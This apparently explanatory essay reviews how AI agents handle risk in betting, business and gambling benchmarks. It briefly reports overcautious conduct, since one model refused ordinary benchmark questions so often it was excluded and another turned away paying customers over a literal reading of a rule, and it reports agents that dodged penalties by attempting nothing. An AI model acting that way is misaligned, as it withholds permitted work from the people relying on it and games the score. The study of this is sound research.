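Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 ended in ruin. The last column compares the log loss of the agent's forecasts with that of the forecasts implied by the bookmakers' odds. Log loss is higher when a forecast gave less probability to what happened, so a positive gap means the agent's forecasts were worse than the bookmakers'.

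Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking, but many didn't apply it. In 9 runs the agent bet without following a principled rule, and in 7 it wrote Kelly code but never used it to bet. In one run, Kimi wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount but couldn't use it because of repeated formatting errors in its commands. The run ended with Kimi accidentally betting 98 percent of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton, the kind of bet an expected-value maximizer might place on purpose.

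GPT-5.4 also discussed the Kelly formula at length and then used simpler rules, typically staking 4 to 8 percent of its bankroll, but none of its runs ended in ruin.

### Bad forecasts and large stakes

Grady and colleagues identify poor forecasting as the main cause of the losses, and the theory of the Kelly rule shows how large such losses can be. At fair odds, a full Kelly bettor's growth rate equals the market's log loss minus the bettor's own. A bettor whose log loss is 0.016 higher than the market's would lose about 80 percent of typical wealth over 100 matches while following the formula. With a gap of 0.08, almost nothing would be left. The bookmakers also take a margin of about 5 percent, so even a bettor whose forecasts exactly matched the market's would lose about 5 percent of every stake on average.

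In the opening match of one Claude Opus 4.6 run, the mistake was in the forecast, not in how the agent carried out its staking plan. The agent's forecasting model gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40 percent chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions. The odds implied about 12 percent after removing the bookmaker's margin. A win would pay seven times the stake in profit, so by the agent's forecast the bet had an expected profit of 221 percent. An expected-value maximizer that trusted this forecast would have staked everything. The Kelly stake was 0.401 − 0.599/7, or 32 percent of the bankroll. The agent planned to stake about a quarter of that and did so, betting 7.7 percent of the bankroll, which it lost when Burnley lost the match.

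If the market's estimate was right, the correct stake was zero. Staking everything would have ended in ruin 88 percent of the time. A bettor who kept repeating the mistake would lose about 18 percent of wealth per bet in the long run at the full Kelly stake, but only about 2 percent at the stake the agent chose. The small stake left the agent time to discover that its forecasts gave too much weight to home advantage and to rebuild them around the bookmakers' odds. It finished the season almost even after falling to about 61 percent of its starting money.

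Poor forecasts explain why agents lost money better than why they went broke, because an agent without an edge could always bet pennies. One GPT-5.4 agent found that its log loss was 0.974 against the market's 0.971, and it staked a penny on 60 percent of matchdays. The ruined runs usually combined poor forecasts with careless staking. On the second matchday, one Gemini run staked 38 percent of its bankroll on thirteen simultaneous bets. Another accepted bets with an expected loss of up to 10 percent by its own forecasts, which an expected-value maximizer would have refused. Cautious staking didn't always prevent ruin, though, since the ruined GLM-5 run sized its bets at a quarter of the Kelly amount.

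Better forecasts were probably possible with the same data. A human with two years' experience of football models spent a week on the task and earned 5.1 percent on 39 bets, although by their own estimates the strategy had a 38 percent chance of losing money. When Grady and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the list of techniques that experts had used to grade strategies, its average return over three runs rose to −0.7 percent. All these results come from one season, so luck could account for much of the difference between the better strategies.

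### Newer models running a company

Newer models still go bankrupt in some simulations. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave 16 models $1 million each to run a simulated software company for 500 days. Each model set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with large customers. A run ended if cash fell below zero; otherwise, the score was the cash left at the end. Each model had three runs, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy.

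Claude Fable 5 went bankrupt once, and its best run finished with $12.6 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt twice, both times around day 190, but finished its third run with $11.3 million. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, and its best run finished with $365,000. If bankruptcy counts as zero, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about $3.8 million, at least ten times as much as Qwen. An owner who cares only about expected final cash should therefore prefer GPT-5.6 Sol to Qwen, but one with log utility should prefer Qwen.

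The evidence points more towards poor management by GPT-5.6 Sol than a decision to weigh and accept the risk of ruin. A simple program with fixed rules, which Chen and colleagues tuned by searching over its settings, finished with $15.8 million, more than any model in any run, so high returns didn't require a two-in-three chance of bankruptcy. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run, also made much larger errors than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 when predicting their cash four weeks ahead.

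In some business simulations, agents usually avoid bankruptcy. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where agents run a simulated vending-machine business for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200.

### Slot machines and the freedom to change the stake

A football bettor or a company manager may wrongly believe that a risk is worth taking. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler game, a slot machine that paid three times the stake with probability 0.3, so each bet lost 10 percent of the stake on average. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA-3.1-8B, started each game with $100 and could stop at any time. An agent that knew the odds and maximized expected money would stop immediately.

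With stakes fixed at $10, the models went bankrupt in 0 to 3.1 percent of games. When they could choose any stake from $5 to $100, the rates ranged from 5 to 72 percent. Part of this difference comes from bet size alone. Someone who bets $10 at a time must lose at least ten bets to go broke, and the chance of losing ten in a row is 2.8 percent. A single $100 bet bankrupts them 70 percent of the time.

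Lee and colleagues therefore ran a control in which one group staked a fixed maximum every round and the other chose any amount up to the same maximum. Averaged over three models, the group that chose went bankrupt more often at every maximum from $10 to $70, by 7 to 45 percentage points. This happened because it kept playing, not because it bet more, since its stakes could never exceed the other group's. In a broader comparison with a $70 maximum, GPT-4o-mini staked $15 to $20 on average but played for 17 to 20 rounds.

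Another control gave LLaMA-3.1-8B one additional freedom at a time.

| Rule for the stake | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| $70 every round | 2% |
| Model chooses once, up to $70 | 5% |
| Model chooses every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Model chooses every round, up to $100 | 80% |

The jump came when the model could change its stake after each result. But the fixed-stake control doesn't fully isolate the model's reaction to losses. In a similar comparison, the model placed a bet in only 56 of 100 fixed-stake games, so some of the gap reflects whether it played at all. A $70 loss also leaves $30, too little for another $70 stake, which may be why play usually stopped after such a loss.

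Changing the prompts provides the most direct test of whether the models maximized expected value. Telling them explicitly to do so reduced the extra bankruptcies that came with choosing the stake, in every model that had them, but telling them to maximize their final balance didn't. Maximizing expected value prevents ruin in an unfavourable game, so these bankruptcies are evidence that the models weren't doing it.

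Goals had a stronger effect on bankruptcy than instructions to maximize reward. In a second game, the models chose each round between a safe exit and three gambles that lose money on average. Asking them to set their own profit target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to 36 percent, while asking them to maximize reward made no clear difference. A target can justify larger risks, since large bets give a gambler the best chance of reaching it when the odds are bad. But the models raised their targets during play in nearly half of these games, so reaching a target often didn't make them stop.

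### Attitudes to risk in single choices

In simple hypothetical choices, newer models behave much more like expected-value maximizers. For the Rethink Priorities study *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. They varied the sure amount to find where each model switched. A risk-neutral model scores about 9.5 on their scale, and lower scores mean more caution. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49.

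Most older models could calculate expected values too, but the details of a scenario more often led them to choose against the calculation. Claude Opus 5 still does this. It was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios, while most other current models stayed close to risk-neutral. In one scenario it managed a teachers' pension fund and had to choose between a sure return of 6 percent a year for a decade and an even chance of 12 or 2 percent. It calculated that the second option had the higher expected value, but chose the first because a shortfall would harm the pensioners. This is more cautious than the Kelly rule, which favors the second option because its expected growth rate is about 6.9 percent a year. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis.

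Even the nearly risk-neutral models became more cautious as the amounts grew. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral about a gamble worth $10 on average, but gave up about 8 percent of the expected value to avoid one worth $10 million. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the figure rose from about 5 percent to about 15 percent. Someone with log utility and no other money would give up 13 percent at either size.

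Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in July, when they found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse. Each model chose between two investment portfolios and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster assumed that the model preferred the portfolio with the higher value of

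μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ is the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive β means that the model dislikes risk, and the estimates ranged from 0.003 to 0.011.

These models were less cautious than the label suggests. A Kelly investor, who maximizes expected log wealth, has a β of about 0.005, because ln(1 + r) is roughly r − r²/2 for a return of r. Eight of the twelve models were at or below that value, so they accepted about as much risk as a Kelly investor or more. For example, they would prefer a portfolio with an expected return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 30 percent to one with an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent. The other four would choose the safer portfolio.

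The two studies mostly tested different models. Buchanan and Foster tested models that answer without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Haiku, and many were older. But the choice of models doesn't fully explain the different results, because Qwen3-8B was in both studies and was close to risk-neutral in the dollar gambles but mildly risk-averse in the portfolio choices.

Difficulty with the arithmetic can't explain this either, since the portfolio prompts stated the expected return. The investment setting is a more likely cause. In Mikaelson and colleagues' investment scenario, even GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse, perhaps because training text contains so much advice about prudent investing. The answer format may also matter. Older GPT models moved closer to risk neutrality when they could reason before answering, which Buchanan and Foster's design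 didn't allow.

### What a single gamble can't measure

A single small gamble can't show whether an agent is a Kelly bettor or an expected-value maximizer, who would stake everything on a favorable bet. A Kelly bettor with 10,000 tokens elsewhere values an even chance of 20 tokens or none at 9.995 tokens, and an expected-value maximizer values it at 10. Their choices differ noticeably only when they can stake a large part of their wealth, and the difference grows when they do so repeatedly.

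The same problem applies to ruin. A model that would send the delivery robot through the crowd once, at a 1 percent risk, might refuse to do it again or might do it on every trip. Its answer about one trip doesn't show which, and the risk builds up only if it repeats the choice. Mikaelson and colleagues also used only even odds, and they acknowledge that rare, extreme outcomes need separate tests.

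An agent's attitude to risk in hypothetical choices may also fail to predict how much it bets. OpenAI's models were close to risk-neutral in the token gamble by GPT-5.1, yet GPT-5.4 generally staked a small share of its bankroll in the football season, even on bets it expected to be profitable. One explanation is that it was instructed to pursue long-term growth. An agent can be risk-neutral when a question leaves the objective open and still follow a different objective when given one.

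### Losses without ruin

A short trial can also miss risk that builds up over time. In December 2026, three current models each invented and ran five real businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Each business started with $1,000 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 lost money, but none went broke.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Largest loss |
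|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $311 |

At the average rate of loss, $1,000 would have lasted about 18 days, and the business that lost the most would have run out of money in about six, so surviving for 77 hours is weak evidence of careful risk management. These figures aren't forecasts, because spending might have slowed after the launch or sales might have grown.

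GPT-6.2 Astra came first mainly because it did the least. Faisal reports that it spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read a delivery rule too literally. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all 15 businesses. Similarly, the agents in Li and Shi's inaction trap avoided penalties by attempting nothing.

### What this says about training on reward

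None of these studies isolates the effect of reward-based training. The football benchmark used log wealth to score finished models. It includes three earlier seasons intended for training, but Grady and colleagues don't report training a model on them. The slot-machine prompts changed the models' instructions but not the rewards used to train them. The trend towards risk neutrality across generations is also hard to attribute to reward, because developers change model size, data and training methods at the same time. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, doesn't follow the trend.

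Buchanan and Foster come closest to an experiment on training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of an investor with a chosen β. When the target β was 0.0045, close to the Kelly investor's, the trained model's choices on new portfolios implied a β of 0.0046. When the target was 0.0001, which is nearly risk-neutral, the choices implied a β of 0.00009. Training can therefore set a model's attitude to risk precisely, at least for single portfolio choices. But they trained the model to copy target choices, and did not reward it for its winnings or let it bet repeatedly.

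Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model on the same bets, rewarding some for the change in wealth and others for the change in log wealth. Some copies would make one bet per episode and others many, as in Verbruggen and colleagues' experiments with small networks. Researchers could then give every copy the correct odds and a working betting tool, and compare the stakes it plans with the stakes it places.

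Until someone runs such a test, the bankruptcies in these studies are poor evidence that reward training produces agents that knowingly accept ruin. Most of the agents misjudged the odds, failed to carry out their plans or kept playing a losing game. Better forecasting and execution would remove many of these failures, but not the overbetting that comes from maximizing expected wealth.
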